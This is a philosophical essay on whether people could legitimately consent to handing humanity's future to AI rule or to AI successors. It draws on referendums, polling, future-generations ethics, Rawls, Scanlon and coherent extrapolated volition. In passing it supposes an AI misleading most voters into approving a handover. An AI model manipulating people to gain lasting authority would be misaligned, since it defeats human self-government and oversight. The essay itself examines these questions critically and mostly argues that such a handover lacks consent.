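A democracy has voluntarily given up self-government before. Newfoundland, now part of Canada, was a self-governing dominion of the British Empire with fewer than 300,000 people when the Depression nearly bankrupted it. By 1933, interest on its debt consumed more than 60 percent of the government's revenue. A British royal commission recommended suspending its parliament and putting a governor and six appointed commissioners in charge, all answerable to London. The prime minister, Frederick Alderdice, had promised voters a say on any such plan but didn't give them one. The legislature accepted the plan in late 1933, and the commissioners took over in February 1934.

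Newfoundland's government by commission was meant to last until the country could support itself and its people asked for self-government back. The country could support itself by the early 1940s, when American and Canadian military bases brought jobs, but Britain waited for the war to end. In 1946 Newfoundlanders elected a convention to recommend options for a referendum. The convention voted against offering union with Canada, but Britain put that option on the ballot anyway. In June 1948, about 45 percent of voters chose self-government, 41 percent chose union with Canada and 14 percent chose to keep the commission. In a run-off in July, union with Canada won by 52 percent to 48, a margin of about 7,000 votes.

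Newfoundlanders got their choice back partly because Britain had promised it and partly because Britain had little reason to break that promise. Governing the island had cost Britain money and brought it few benefits. The commissioners also relied on local people to staff the courts, police and post offices, so Newfoundlanders kept their experience of running a government. British politicians asked awkward questions in their own parliament. Even with these advantages, Newfoundlanders waited 14 years, and London decided when they could vote and what they could vote for. An AI with lasting authority might not need anyone's cooperation or have to answer to another parliament.

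Newfoundland's 1948 vote to join Canada is a weak precedent for a narrow majority ending its own people. The vote ended Newfoundland as a separate country over the objections of nearly half the voters, but those voters gained representation in the Canadian parliament and a provincial legislature, where they could keep opposing the people who had beaten them. A handover to AI would leave the losing side with no comparable means of opposition.

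### Making approval harder

If 60 percent isn't enough, voters could require a larger majority. A two-thirds rule would still allow a handover that 1.9 billion adults opposed. A nine-tenths rule would reduce this to 580 million, but slightly more than that could then block everyone else. A higher threshold favours the status quo, which seems reasonable when people can correct a mistaken refusal but not a mistaken handover, although people could also die because of the delay.

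Requiring a larger majority gives limited protection against shared mistakes. In the example above, misleading evidence leads 60 percent of people to vote for a bad handover, and a two-thirds rule would block it. But when the evidence is sound, only 60 percent recognise a good handover, so the rule would block that one too. If an AI misled 95 percent of voters, even a nine-tenths rule would let a bad handover through.

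Intimidation can also produce a large majority. In March 1933, the German parliament passed the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's government make laws by itself. The act needed two-thirds of the votes and passed by 444 to 94, with stormtroopers in the chamber and the communist deputies under arrest or in hiding. It was due to lapse after four years, but by then Hitler controlled the parliament, which renewed it.

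Voting more than once gives people a chance to reconsider. In 427 BC, the Athenian assembly voted to kill all the men of Mytilene, a city that had rebelled, and sent a ship with the order. The next day the assembly debated the decision again and narrowly voted to reverse it. A second ship arrived just in time to save most of the men.

Repeated votes make a handover more likely if its supporters need to win only one of them. Suppose a vote is held every ten years, the votes are independent, and supporters have a 10 percent chance of winning each one. They would have a 65 percent chance of winning at least once in a century. Requiring three wins in a row would reduce their chance to less than 1 percent. Holding the votes 25 years apart would also give every child alive at the first one a chance to vote in the second, and would leave more time to discover a shared mistake. But voters who had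 grown up with persuasive AI might be easier to manipulate.

Another safeguard is to give each people a veto. India and China together have more than a third of the world's population, and under a simple majority they would need few allies to decide the future of Iceland. The European Union requires every member state to ratify changes to its treaties. After Irish voters rejected the Lisbon Treaty in 2008, other governments offered Ireland guarantees on matters such as tax and neutrality, and the Irish approved the treaty in a second vote in 2009. The veto won them some concessions, but the episode also suggests that if a small country refused a handover, others would keep asking.

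A veto for each people would not protect minorities spread across many countries. If every country voted 60 to 40 in favour, no country would use its veto, and the handover would still overrule the same 2.3 billion adults. The Kurds, who have no state, would probably not get a veto unless someone first settled which groups count as peoples, which again raises the problem of defining the electorate.

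If people vote on a handover, a large majority in every country, repeated over several decades, would be much better than a single vote won by 60 percent, because it would make a rash or mistaken decision less likely. But those who kept voting no would still not have given the AI their permission.

### What people tell pollsters

Supporters of a handover would probably lose a vote in the United States today. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) describes a November 2026 survey in which Blue Rose Research asked just over 2,000 American adults about futures that AI companies regard as successes. Of those surveyed, 68 percent wanted humans to make all major decisions, 67 percent viewed an AI-run future negatively, and 59 percent rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI. In addition, 58 percent said they would push a button to stop AI from advancing if they could. ITIF's *Polling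 as Propaganda* (2026) had dismissed an earlier Blue Rose survey on AI as a messaging document for the Democratic Party, so comparing these results with other pollsters' would be useful.

AP-NORC surveyed 2,140 American adults in September 2026, and about eight in ten thought keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important priority for the government (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The shares were similar among Democrats and Republicans. In spring 2026, YouGov asked 1,099 American citizens how much they trusted AI to "make ethical decisions", and 23 percent answered "a great deal" or "a fair amount", while 64 percent answered "not much" or "not at all" (YouGov, 2026).

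Most polls ask about the pace of AI development, and their wording matters a good deal. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five of them. AP-NORC asked whether AI technology in the US was "developing too fast, not developing fast enough, or developing at about the right place" (presumably a misprint for "pace"), and 64 percent said too fast. In the same month, Quinnipiac University asked whether companies should stop or slow down "developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated", keep the current pace or move faster, and 77 percent chose stopping or slowing down. CBS News and YouGov asked what companies should do about the speed of AI research and development. The options "stop development" and "slow down development" did not mention safety, and only 55 percent chose one of them. The samples also differed, but the mention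 of safety probably explains much of the gap.

Opinion outside the United States seems less settled. In a nine-country survey described in Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets*, between 41 and 45 percent of people in Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary were neutral or unsure about AI's merits. The World Economic Forum's *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?* (2019) reported that a quarter of Europeans surveyed would rather have AI than politicians make policy decisions.

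The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a research organisation, surveyed 1,103 people in 69 countries. Of these, 65.8 percent said AI should never decide the rules everyone lives under, even if it decided more accurately than humans. Only 3.7 percent wanted an AI to make their community's decisions for them and only 8.4 percent wanted another human to, while about half preferred to decide with an AI helping them understand the issues. Yet 36.6 percent agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than elected representatives. The results suggest that many people can think an AI would govern better without wanting it to govern. However, CIP recruited people online, two-thirds of them under 35, and does not present the results as representative of any country.

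If a poll in 2035 found 80 percent of people in favour of a handover, that would not be consent. A sample of 2,000 people can show what everyone else would probably say, but it can't consent on their behalf. People also answer polls quickly, knowing that nothing will happen to them as a result. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a survey of 1,502 registered American voters in which AI came last of 13 issues they cared about. Someone who has given a subject so little thought may answer quite differently once the decision is real.

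Polls are better evidence that people have not consented than that they have. A patient can refuse surgery without filling in a form, and if she has told a nurse that she doesn't want it, the surgeon can't treat her later silence as consent. Similarly, people's daily use of AI can't be treated as tacit acceptance of AI rule if they tell pollsters that they don't want AI to decide for them. In the Rutgers survey, 72 percent of Americans had used a major AI tool, but fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision on a loan or a prisoner's parole without human supervision.

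## Who may speak for people not yet born

People who have not been born cannot give their views on a handover to AI, although it could shape their whole lives. Someone would have to speak for them, and what a proxy could properly say depends on which future people the proxy represents.

Some people will be born whatever anyone decides. If humanity lives on under AI rule, they will grow up under it, and the handover could harm them, benefit them, or both. Other people will exist only if humanity continues. Replacing humanity with AI would mainly affect this group, by preventing them from existing.

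Future people also have no way to push back, whereas a foreign government left out of the decision could threaten to retaliate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* points out that the living can leave later generations with too few options, but people in the remote future cannot affect the well-being of anyone alive today.

### Different choices, different people

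A decision to hand the future to AI would affect which people are born. About 130 million babies are born each year, so some 100 million are in the womb at any moment. Nearly all of these would be born with or without a handover tomorrow, but most children conceived later would be different people. A couple who stayed up to watch news of the handover, for example, would conceive at a different moment, from a different sperm, and so have a different child. After a few decades, probably none of the babies born under AI rule would have existed without the handover.

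A choice that determines who will exist seems to make none of those people worse off. This is the non-identity problem, which Derek Parfit made famous in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* describes one of his examples, in which a community uses up its natural resources. Life is slightly better for two centuries and much worse after that. But the people who live in the worse period would never have existed if the community had conserved its resources. As long as their lives are worth living, the community has not made things worse for any of them. If an act can be wrong only when it is bad for somebody, the community did nothing wrong, which is hard to believe.

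A handover could follow the same pattern. Suppose AI rule brings cures and wealth to people now alive, and two centuries later their descendants resent having no say. A defender of the handover could tell those descendants that they owe their lives to it.

A few philosophers, such as David Boonin, accept that choices like this aren't wrong. The usual counterexample is Gregory Kavka's story of a couple who accept $50,000 to conceive a child and give him to a rich man as a slave. The child's life is worth living, and without the contract the couple would have had a different child or none. Surely the couple have wronged him, even though they haven't made him worse off.

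One explanation is that everyone has a right not to be born a slave. People can violate a right without leaving its holder worse off. In James Woodward's example, a ticket agent refuses to sell Smith a seat on a plane because of his race, and the plane then crashes, killing everyone aboard. The refusal saves Smith's life, but the agent still wronged him. Hurley and Weinberg, in *Whose Problem Is Non-Identity?*, likewise argue that theories concerned only with producing the best outcome cannot explain why the victims in these cases have a complaint.

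Parfit replied that if someone is glad of the act that violated his right, perhaps we can treat him as having waived that right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to the case of a surgeon who opens the chest of an unconscious patient in urgent need of a heart operation, which nobody thinks is wrong. But that patient already exists and needs the operation, whereas Kavka's couple create the person whose waiver they then assume, and they do it for money. David Velleman also denies that a child who is glad to have been born has given up his birthright.

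The appeal to rights may be too broad, because it implies that an enslaved couple with no hope of escape would wrong any child they had. Hallie Liberto suggests that the wrong in Kavka's case is exploitation. Kavka's couple profit unfairly at their child's expense, and the enslaved couple do not. A generation that handed its descendants' self-government to AI to get cures for itself would resemble the couple who took the $50,000. A generation that did so because a hostile AI would otherwise kill everyone would be more like the enslaved parents.

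Rahul Kumar avoids the problem in another way, through contractualism, the family of views on which right principles are those nobody could reasonably reject. He thinks people must justify their principles to types of person, described in general terms. *Navigating Nonidentity* explains that, on his view, we wrong a future person if we treat her according to a principle that someone of her type could reject. For example, a builder who skimps on a school's wiring wrongs whichever pupils later attend. Katz notes that this approach leaves the fact that different choices produce different people entirely out of the deliberation. Someone born under AI rule could then object as a person with no say in her society's future, and the fact that she would not otherwise exist would not answer her objection.

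Kumar's approach seems right, at least for a handover that people survive. Whoever approves one will know that people will live under it and roughly what they will lose.

### Rights that nobody holds yet

Hillel Steiner, who thought people could waive even the right to own themselves, denied in *An Essay on Rights* (1994) that future people have any rights against us. On his theory, having a right means being able to enforce or waive another person's duty, and people whose lives will never overlap with ours can do neither. If he is right, handing the future to AI doesn't require them to waive any rights, because they have none against us.

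Many philosophers think instead that rights protect interests, but Herstein (2012) shows that the non-identity argument seems to rule out future people's rights on that theory too. In *Ontology and the Paradox of Future Generations*, Earl (2011) sets out three claims that cannot all be true: we have obligations to future generations, future generations do not exist, and we can have obligations only to what exists. He gives up the first claim.

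Steiner's theory has implications that are hard to accept. It implies that someone who buries a bomb under a school, set to go off in 2150, would violate no obligation to the children it kills. It also implies that babies have no rights, since they cannot enforce or waive anything.

Feinberg (1974) offers a better account in *The Rights of Animals and Unborn Generations*. We don't know who will be alive in five hundred years, but we know they will need space, fertile soil and fresh air, and that we can affect those interests now. He compares them to shadowy figures in the distance, at whom we mustn't throw bombs even if we can't tell who they are or how many there are. Their rights depend on their coming to exist. Similarly, the law can hold property for an unborn child, whose claim lapses if the child dies before birth.

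Gheaus bases the protection of future people on a duty to children now alive, without relying on future people's rights. She argues that adults owe living children enough resources to raise children of their own, who must have the same opportunity in turn, and so on indefinitely. Her argument is about resources, but it could plausibly extend to self-government. An eight-year-old today may have a claim to raise children in a society that those children can help direct.

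### People who never exist

Rights that depend on a person coming to exist don't protect people whom replacement would prevent from existing. Feinberg imagined the whole world converting to an ascetic religion and agreeing to have no more children. He thought the end of humanity would be a deeply moving tragedy but would "violate no one's rights". Kumar's approach seems to lead to the same conclusion, because if a type of person has no members, there is nobody to wrong.

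Everyone in Feinberg's example agrees voluntarily, however, so it does not support killing or forced sterilisation. It also does not settle whether separate private decisions not to have children could amount to such an agreement. The last generation of children might grow up wanting families, and if Gheaus is right, adults could not make that choice for them.

Someone who thinks even a voluntary extinction would be wrong can appeal to impersonal reasons, which don't depend on harm to any particular person. Total utilitarians, for example, want the greatest sum of well-being, so they regard the absence of billions of happy lives as a very great loss. Jan Narveson replied that morality favours making people happy but is neutral about creating more happy people. Thornley (2024) notes in *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views* that such views typically imply that, other things being equal,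 nobody is ever required to create extra people.

Adding up well-being also implies that a population whose lives are barely worth living can be a better outcome than one whose members are much better off, if it is large enough. Parfit called this conclusion repugnant. For example, ten billion people with a well-being of 100 each have a total of one trillion, but two trillion people with a well-being of 1 each have a total of two trillion.

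The total view doesn't favour humans either. If AI systems could have happier lives than people, or much more numerous ones, replacing humans might be better on that view. Someone could instead value human languages, music and family life for their own sake, which would be a reason to keep humans in particular. But all of these reasons bear on whether replacement would be good, and none of them identifies a person who has a claim to waive. A proxy who said yes or no on behalf of people who will never exist would be representing no one.

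### What a guardian may give up

People who will live under an AI ruler need someone to speak for them. Feinberg distinguishes an agent who merely passes on instructions from an expert who uses her own judgement for a client. Competent adults can dismiss either, or tell an agent to waive a right. Babies can do neither, but the law still lets others represent them.

Doctors and courts mainly use two standards when they decide for a patient. Under substituted judgement, they choose what the patient would have chosen, based on what she used to say and value. When there is no such evidence, as with small children, they choose what is in the patient's best interests.

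Substituted judgement works badly for people who have never been able to form a view. In 1977, the highest court in Massachusetts explained why doctors could withhold chemotherapy from Joseph Saikewicz, a 67-year-old man with leukaemia who had been profoundly intellectually disabled all his life. The judges tried to work out what he would have wanted if he had been competent but had taken his disability into account. It is hard to see how anyone could know that. The views of future people are even harder to work out, because they would depend on the decision itself. People who grew up under a kind AI might well approve of an arrangement that would appal them if they had grown up governing themselves.

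The best-interests standard is more promising. If an AI would keep future people healthy, safe and free in their daily lives, a proxy would have to take that seriously. But their interests also include deciding things for themselves. Feinberg argued in "The Child's Right to an Open Future" (1980) that adults hold some of a child's rights in trust until she is old enough to use them. By this standard, a proxy should be very reluctant to accept anything that future people could not undo.

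Critics of Feinberg point out that no upbringing leaves every option open, since a child who spends her afternoons on the violin won't become a footballer. Human governments also close off options for later generations, for instance by letting a forest disappear. But a permanent handover would be closer to never teaching a child to read than to giving her violin lessons, because it would take away later generations' power to choose among whatever options remained.

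Guardians may give up part of what a ward has. In 1969, Kentucky's highest court let surgeons take a kidney from Jerry Strunk, a 27-year-old with a mental age of about six, to save his brother. The judges thought his brother's death would hurt Jerry more than losing the kidney. No court would have let the surgeons take his heart. A guardian can sometimes refuse treatment that would keep a dying ward alive, but only because the treatment would be worse for the ward than going without it.

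Parents can't sacrifice a child to their own ideals. The US Supreme Court said in 1944 that parents "may be free to become martyrs themselves" but may not make martyrs of their children. Feinberg describes a New Jersey case in which a heavily pregnant Jehovah's Witness refused a blood transfusion. The court wasn't sure it could have overruled her for her own sake, but it ordered the transfusion for the sake of the unborn child.

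By these standards, a proxy could accept the permanent loss of future people's self-government only if keeping it would be worse for them, for example because nothing else could prevent a catastrophe. Cures for people alive today would not justify the loss. Living people are poor proxies because they stand to gain from handing the future to AI, and trustees generally may not profit from a trust without permission. Some countries have offices that represent future people, though living people appoint and pay the officials.

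It is also unclear how much a proxy's refusal should count. Floris (2026) observes that philosophers often assume distant future people are our moral equals, and asks whether our duties to them are as stringent as our duties to one another. If births continued at today's rate for a thousand years, 130 billion people would be born, about 16 for each person now alive. A proxy with a vote for each of them would always outvote the living, as would a proxy with a vote for each of the world's chickens. The number of future people also depends entirely on what people do now, as *Duties to Future Generations* points out, so the decision would determine how many votes their proxy had.

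The law gives the remote future much less power than that. Feinberg quotes a legal textbook explaining that nobody may leave a fortune to accumulate for a hundred years and then go to their descendants, because this would keep the property from the living for too long. A proxy who could object to irreversible decisions, but had no block of votes, would protect what matters most to future people without letting them outvote everyone alive.

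### Jonas on the suicide of humanity

The philosopher Hans Jonas thought no one could ever agree to humanity's end. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), he accepted that an individual may have a right to suicide, at least in some circumstances, but held that humanity never has one.

Jonas (1972) had begun to develop this view some years earlier in *Technology and Responsibility*, where he argued that older moral rules dealt with people who were alive at the same time and whose actions had effects close at hand. Modern technology can affect the whole planet for a very long time, sometimes irreversibly. He concluded that the survival of the species was "more than a prudential duty of its present members".

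One of Jonas's reasons in the later book was that we may not gamble everything other people have in order to make things better, though he accepted, like Hansson, that people have to be allowed to put others at some risk. He thought a statesman may risk his nation's existence to save it from destruction, but not to bring about a glorious future. He added that nobody can obtain or presume future humanity's consent to its own non-existence.

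His deeper reason was that humans are the only beings known to be capable of responsibility. He thought their first responsibility was to make sure such beings continue to exist. They don't owe this to any particular future person, so the non-identity problem doesn't apply.

Feinberg's imaginary pact, in which everyone stops having children, is a problem for the argument from consent because it leaves no future person whose consent is missing. The Claremont Review of Books' *technology philosophy and faith* mentions the related objection that what does not yet exist cannot claim rights. Jonas turned to nature for an answer. He thought that living things have purposes, which give their existence a value that people ought to protect. Theis (2019), in *The Ethics of Responsibility*, explains that Jonas believed only metaphysics could justify the step from what is to what ought to be. Many philosophers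 don't accept that step, and people who reject his metaphysics could reasonably ask why it should bind them.

The argument from responsibility may not rule out replacing humans with AI. If what matters is that responsible beings continue to exist, AI successors that could take responsibility might also meet that condition. Jonas wrote about human beings and would surely have disliked this idea, but he would need another reason to reject it.

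His point about gambling is harder to answer, and it doesn't depend on his metaphysics. Nobody can yet be sure that AI successors would be responsible, or that they would have any experiences. Replacing humanity with them would stake everything on their turning out as their makers hoped. People threatened with certain extinction might be entitled to take that chance, but successionists who simply expect AI to do more with the future don't face that threat.

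### Nobody asks to be born

A successionist could reply that continuing humanity also imposes something on people without their consent, since nobody agrees to be born. Seana Shiffrin developed this thought in a 1999 paper on wrongful life. She imagined a rich man who drops gold bars from a plane as presents for strangers he cannot ask. One bar breaks a man's arm. The victim may be better off overall, but he has a fair complaint. Rescuers may break an unconscious man's arm to pull him from a burning car, because this spares him something worse, but they may not do so just to make him richer.

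Being born is more like receiving the gold bar than being rescued, because it brings pain and eventually death, and nobody was in danger beforehand. Shiffrin thought that parents impose serious burdens on their children and may owe them something for it, but she didn't conclude that people should stop having children.

David Benatar goes further in *Better Never to Have Been* (2006). He holds that the absence of pain is good even if nobody is there to enjoy it, whereas the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody is deprived of it. On this view, never existing has no disadvantages, while every life has some. He concludes that being born is always a harm and that it would be better if humanity died out.

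Most people say they are glad to be alive, which Benatar attributes largely to their overrating their lives. His starting point is also open to doubt. If the absence of pain can be good even when nobody exists to benefit from it, it is hard to see why the absence of pleasure could not be bad even when nobody exists to miss it. He answers that his view explains why creating a miserable child seems wrong but declining to create a happy one does not.

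Even if Benatar is right, his argument gives little support to AI successors, because it favours an empty world over one full of digital minds. The successors would not have agreed to exist either. If they could suffer, creating billions of them would impose on them at least as much as parents impose on children, and might well impose more, because parents don't design their children's characters. If they could not feel anything, they would have no such complaint, but there would be nobody to enjoy the future.

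If humanity continues, people born later can also still decide to have no children, whereas no one could reverse humanity's end. This doesn't fully answer Shiffrin, because someone who has a painful life cannot undo it. But it does mean that the people who would bear the burdens of continuing could decide for themselves whether those burdens were worth it.

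## What people would agree to under fair conditions

Nobody could get actual consent to a handover from everyone it would affect, since some people would refuse and others couldn't answer. In such cases, philosophers often turn to hypothetical consent, the agreement people would give under fair conditions. If everyone would accept a handover once they knew the facts and stopped bargaining for their own advantage, its supporters could argue that going ahead treats nobody unfairly.

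### A contract nobody signed

In *The Original Position* (1973), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all". Suppose you would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday because you didn't know it was valuable, but on Tuesday you learn what it is worth. A court can't fairly make you sell it for $100 on Wednesday just because you would have agreed on Monday. You might have to honour that price if you had actually signed a contract on Monday.

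Dworkin thought hypothetical agreement could still draw attention to other reasons, such as fairness. In his example, poker players discover in the middle of a hand that the deck is one card short. The player who is about to win refuses to throw in the hand, and another player tells him that he would have agreed to do so if asked before the game. This is a good argument only because throwing in the hand is so obviously fair that nobody without a stake in the result would object. If he would have accepted any rule because he was desperate to play, his hypothetical agreement would not show that the rule was fair. The same is true of people who would accept AI rule only because they needed a cure and the AI's owner offered it on no other terms.

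Hypothetical consent matters more when someone can't be asked, as when a doctor finds a man unconscious and bleeding. If he would have agreed to a transfusion, he loses nothing by not being asked. But supporters of a handover can't apply the same reasoning to people who are awake and objecting.

*Party to the Hypothetical Contract* (Fox, 2014) argues that social contract theorists since Dworkin have mostly used hypothetical agreement to justify principles, and have avoided asking why those principles bind anyone. Justification is still worth having. It means showing each person that a policy takes proper account of her interests and that her objection to it is no stronger than other people's objections to the alternatives.

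### Choosing from behind a veil

John Rawls, the American philosopher whom Dworkin was criticising, imagined people choosing the basic rules of their society without knowing their own talents, wealth or beliefs. This "veil of ignorance" stops them from favouring themselves. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls called this situation the original position and argued that people in it would put equal basic liberties first and allow inequalities of wealth only where these helped the worst-off.

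Someone behind the veil wouldn't know whether she is like Alexander, who could live happily under a good enough AI, or like Zhou, who couldn't. Rawls thought people behind the veil would not risk their freedom of religion, because they might belong to a minority faith. They would probably be just as careful with self-government, especially if they could get most of an AI's benefits by delegation. The economist John Harsanyi thought they should instead choose whatever gave the highest average well-being. Suppose everyone starts out equally well off, and a handover would make nine people in ten better off by 10 points and the tenth worse off by 20. The average gain is 7 points, so Harsanyi's choosers would accept the handover and Rawls's would refuse.

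The answer also depends on who is behind the veil of ignorance. The table gives invented scores for how well people's lives would go in three futures. The scores already account for the loss of self-government.

| Future | 8 billion living people | Later humans | Digital minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| People keep control | 60 each | 100 billion, at 60 each | None |
| Handover | 80 each | 100 billion, at 50 each | None |
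| Replacement | 80 each | None | 10 trillion, at 70 each |

If only the living choose, they will prefer a handover or a replacement, since either gives them 80 instead of 60. Rawls met the same difficulty when he asked how much each generation should save. He assumed that the people behind the veil all belonged to one generation but didn't know which. *Rawls on Just Savings and Economic Growth* (Picchio 2024) explains that such people have no reason to save if they care only about themselves, because later generations can't do anything for them in return.

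Rawls at first assumed that the people choosing principles care about their descendants. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he later replaced that assumption with the requirement that they choose a principle they would want all earlier generations to have followed. This requirement counts heavily against a permanent handover. If a principle let people hand over control of humanity's future whenever they stood to gain, only one generation could ever use it. Anyone who wanted that choice for her own generation would have to hope that no earlier one had taken it.

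Rawls called the result the just savings principle. Each generation must save enough to help build just institutions, with poorer generations saving less. Once those institutions are secure, people need only maintain them and what they depend on. Picchio notes that this duty takes priority over raising the living standards of the worst-off people now alive. A generation therefore couldn't give up its successors' free institutions in exchange for cures for itself.

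The principle also weakens one argument for handover, that refusing it would deprive later people of enormous wealth. Rawls didn't think justice required endless growth. In Picchio's example, one policy gives the worst-off 5 units of income and the best-off 12, while a less productive policy gives them 4 and 6. On Rawls's later view, a society may choose the less productive policy, for instance because its members don't want to work so hard. By the same reasoning, people could turn down a more productive AI government. Picchio thinks people behind the veil would hope to belong to a late, rich generation and would choose a principle that required continual growth. But Rawls ranked basic liberties above savings, so even that principle wouldn't let a generation sacrifice its successors' liberty for growth unless people also rejected his ranking.

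If humans of every generation chose together instead, both Harsanyi's choosers and Rawls's would prefer to keep control, because under a handover about 93 percent of all humans would live in later generations and score 50. The group can't decide on replacement without knowing who its members are, but its membership depends on the decision. Replacement leaves no later humans, so every human behind the veil would belong to the last generation and score 80.

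Including every possible person avoids this circle, but gives the choosers a reason to want as many minds as possible. In the table, replacement creates about 93 times as many lives as keeping control, so anyone who counted never existing as a loss would choose replacement. They would also choose a far larger number of lives even if those lives were much worse. In *The Intergenerational Original Position*, Finneron-Burns (2017) finds that none of the three groups both avoids the non-identity problem and yields acceptable principles without contradiction.

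AI minds complicate the choice even if they will exist whatever people decide. Bentham's Bulldog cites an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that there could be a quadrillion times as many digital minds as humans. If that is right, someone who didn't know which she would be could be almost certain that she was digital. If she wanted the best average result, she would care about little except how digital minds fared. If she were as cautious as Rawls expected, she would want to protect whichever group might end up worst off. That would give her reason to reject both permanent AI rule over humans and permanent human rule over digital minds, and to look for a way to share power.

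Rawls thought justice was owed to beings that can have a sense of justice and a conception of their own good. That test doesn't require a human body, so some AI systems could pass it.

### Objections that one person could make

T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) defends a version of contractualism without a veil of ignorance. It holds that an act is wrong if every principle that would permit it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. Like Estlund's test for political authority, Scanlon's gives weight to individual objections, but it applies to right and wrong in general.

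In Scanlon's theory, each objection must be one that a single person could make on her own behalf, so small benefits to many people can't add up to outweigh a terrible burden on one. In his example, an accident at a television station leaves a worker suffering painful electric shocks, and rescuing him would interrupt a World Cup match for 15 minutes. We should rescue him no matter how many millions are watching. The theory therefore gives no weight to the mere fact that a handover might benefit billions of digital minds for every human who lost a say. Each of those minds could still object on its own behalf, however, and one that faced torture under human rule would have a very serious complaint.

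Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, considers four reasons a contractualist might object to human extinction: it would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilization, cause living people pain or death, and cause them psychological trauma. She argues that contractualists can accept only the last two, because people who are never born cannot object and the loss of civilization is not in itself a loss to any particular person.

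On this view, replacing humanity by killing or forcibly sterilising people would be wrong because the victims could object. But nobody would have a complaint under this theory if the last humans freely chose not to have children, as in Feinberg's imaginary pact, and didn't mind AI continuing in their place.

In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, Beard and Kaczmarek (2019) challenge this argument's assumption about merely possible people. Finneron-Burns and Johann Frick, who reach similar conclusions, both assume that such people can't be victims of never having been born. If they could be, extinction would look much worse, but possible digital minds could also object to a world without AI, and possible children could object to every couple who stopped at two, which seems too much to accept.

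The living are a more promising source of further complaints. Samuel Scheffler suggests, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that many of the things people value depend on their expecting humanity to go on. A researcher who spends her career on a cancer treatment that will take a century to develop would lose much of her reason to continue if there were going to be no patients. An AI successor could finish her research, but there would be nobody to treat. Annette Baier and others have argued that living people also owe it to one another, and to the dead, not to deliberately destroy what such long projects depend on.

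The encyclopedia also reports an argument by Catriona McKinnon that creating or speeding up something that could cause extinction undermines people's security even if extinction never happens. If she is right, people have a complaint as soon as a company builds an AI that could replace them. But not everyone has all of these complaints. For example, a contented successionist with no long-term projects might lose nothing she valued if humanity ended quietly after her death.

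### A 1 percent chance that everyone dies

Most supporters of a handover would be offering people a gamble, and contractualists disagree about how to judge gambles. Ex ante contractualists ask what each person could object to beforehand, given her chances, while ex post contractualists ask what she could object to once the outcome is known.

Suppose a handover has a 99 percent chance of giving everyone alive 20 extra healthy years and a 1 percent chance of killing them all. A woman of 30 who would otherwise live another 50 years has an expected gain of 0.99 × 20 − 0.01 × 50, or 19.3 years. She would come out slightly ahead on average even if success gave her only seven extra months. People accept operations with a similar risk of death for smaller benefits, so she might well think the gamble worth taking. A man with ten years left has less to lose. Everyone could therefore have good reason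 to accept the handover before knowing the outcome, and anyone who objected would be asking the others to give up a great deal.

Now suppose the bad outcome happens and the woman loses 50 years. If people had refused a handover that would have gone well, she would have missed 20 extra years, so dying gives her a much more serious complaint than a refusal would have. If her complaint counts in full on the ex post view, however unlikely her death was, she could reasonably reject any principle that allowed the handover, and so could most other people. Larger gains could reverse this result, because missing 500 extra years, for example, might be a more serious loss than losing 50.

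Both views have implausible implications. A strict ex post view seems to forbid air travel, because sooner or later a plane will crash and kill someone on the ground, and her death is far worse for her than a slower journey is for any passenger. The ex ante view can permit too much. Suppose scientists could give a million people an extra year each by picking one of them at random for a fatal experiment. A person with 50 years left would face an expected loss of only 26 minutes, so everyone would expect to gain. If the scientists found out the victim's name first, he would have nothing to gain, and the same view would forbid the experiment.

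In *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, Suikkanen objects that ex ante views give moral weight to irrelevant information about people's identities. His alternative considers both the harm people actually suffer and the risks they live with. By this standard, the woman could complain about both her death and having lived under the threat of it. But people who refuse a handover also live with risks, such as disease and war, and those risks would count in favor of accepting one.

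In a handover, unlike in the plane crash or the experiment, either everyone gains or everyone dies, so nobody would die for other people's benefit. This makes the ex ante view more attractive here, since each person would be taking the risk for her own sake. It also allows a compromise in which each complaint is discounted by the chance that anyone will ever have it. With air travel that chance is close to 100 percent, so the complaint keeps nearly all its weight. With the handover it is 1 percent, so the woman's 50 lost years count as half a year, against 19.8 years for the benefit, and the compromise supports the handover. Bastian Steuwer finds the usual contrast between prospects and outcomes unhelpful, and this example gives some reason to agree.

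The complaints in the bad outcome are therefore decisive only for someone who refuses to discount them. But the ex ante case for the gamble leaves out people's loss of self-government, which would be certain even if everything went well. It also depends heavily on the 1 percent risk of disaster, which somebody would have to estimate. If the real risk were 40 percent, the woman would expect to lose 8 years instead of gaining 19.

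Even when the odds are reliable, a bet can be good for someone who never agreed to it. Dworkin distinguished between a person's antecedent interest, which depends on what she knows when she chooses, and her actual interest, which depends on how things turn out. Before a race, it may be in your antecedent interest to sell your ticket on a long shot for twice what you paid. That doesn't entitle me to take the ticket for that price when your horse is about to win.

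### Agreement by wiser selves

A supporter of handover could say that people refuse only because they know too little or think too slowly. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed building an AI that would act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be, and had "grown up farther together". In his example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, so in a sense Fred wants box B. The AI would make much harder guesses of this kind about everyone alive.

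An AI guided by coherent extrapolated volition would act where people's extrapolated wishes agreed. A strong, clear wish held by 10 percent of people might counter a weak, muddled one held by 60 percent, so this wouldn't be a simple majority vote. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes a later version, in which the AI acts only to the extent that most existing people would want the same thing. Presumably almost no one would want an AI to turn them into paperclips, for example, but people might agree about little else.

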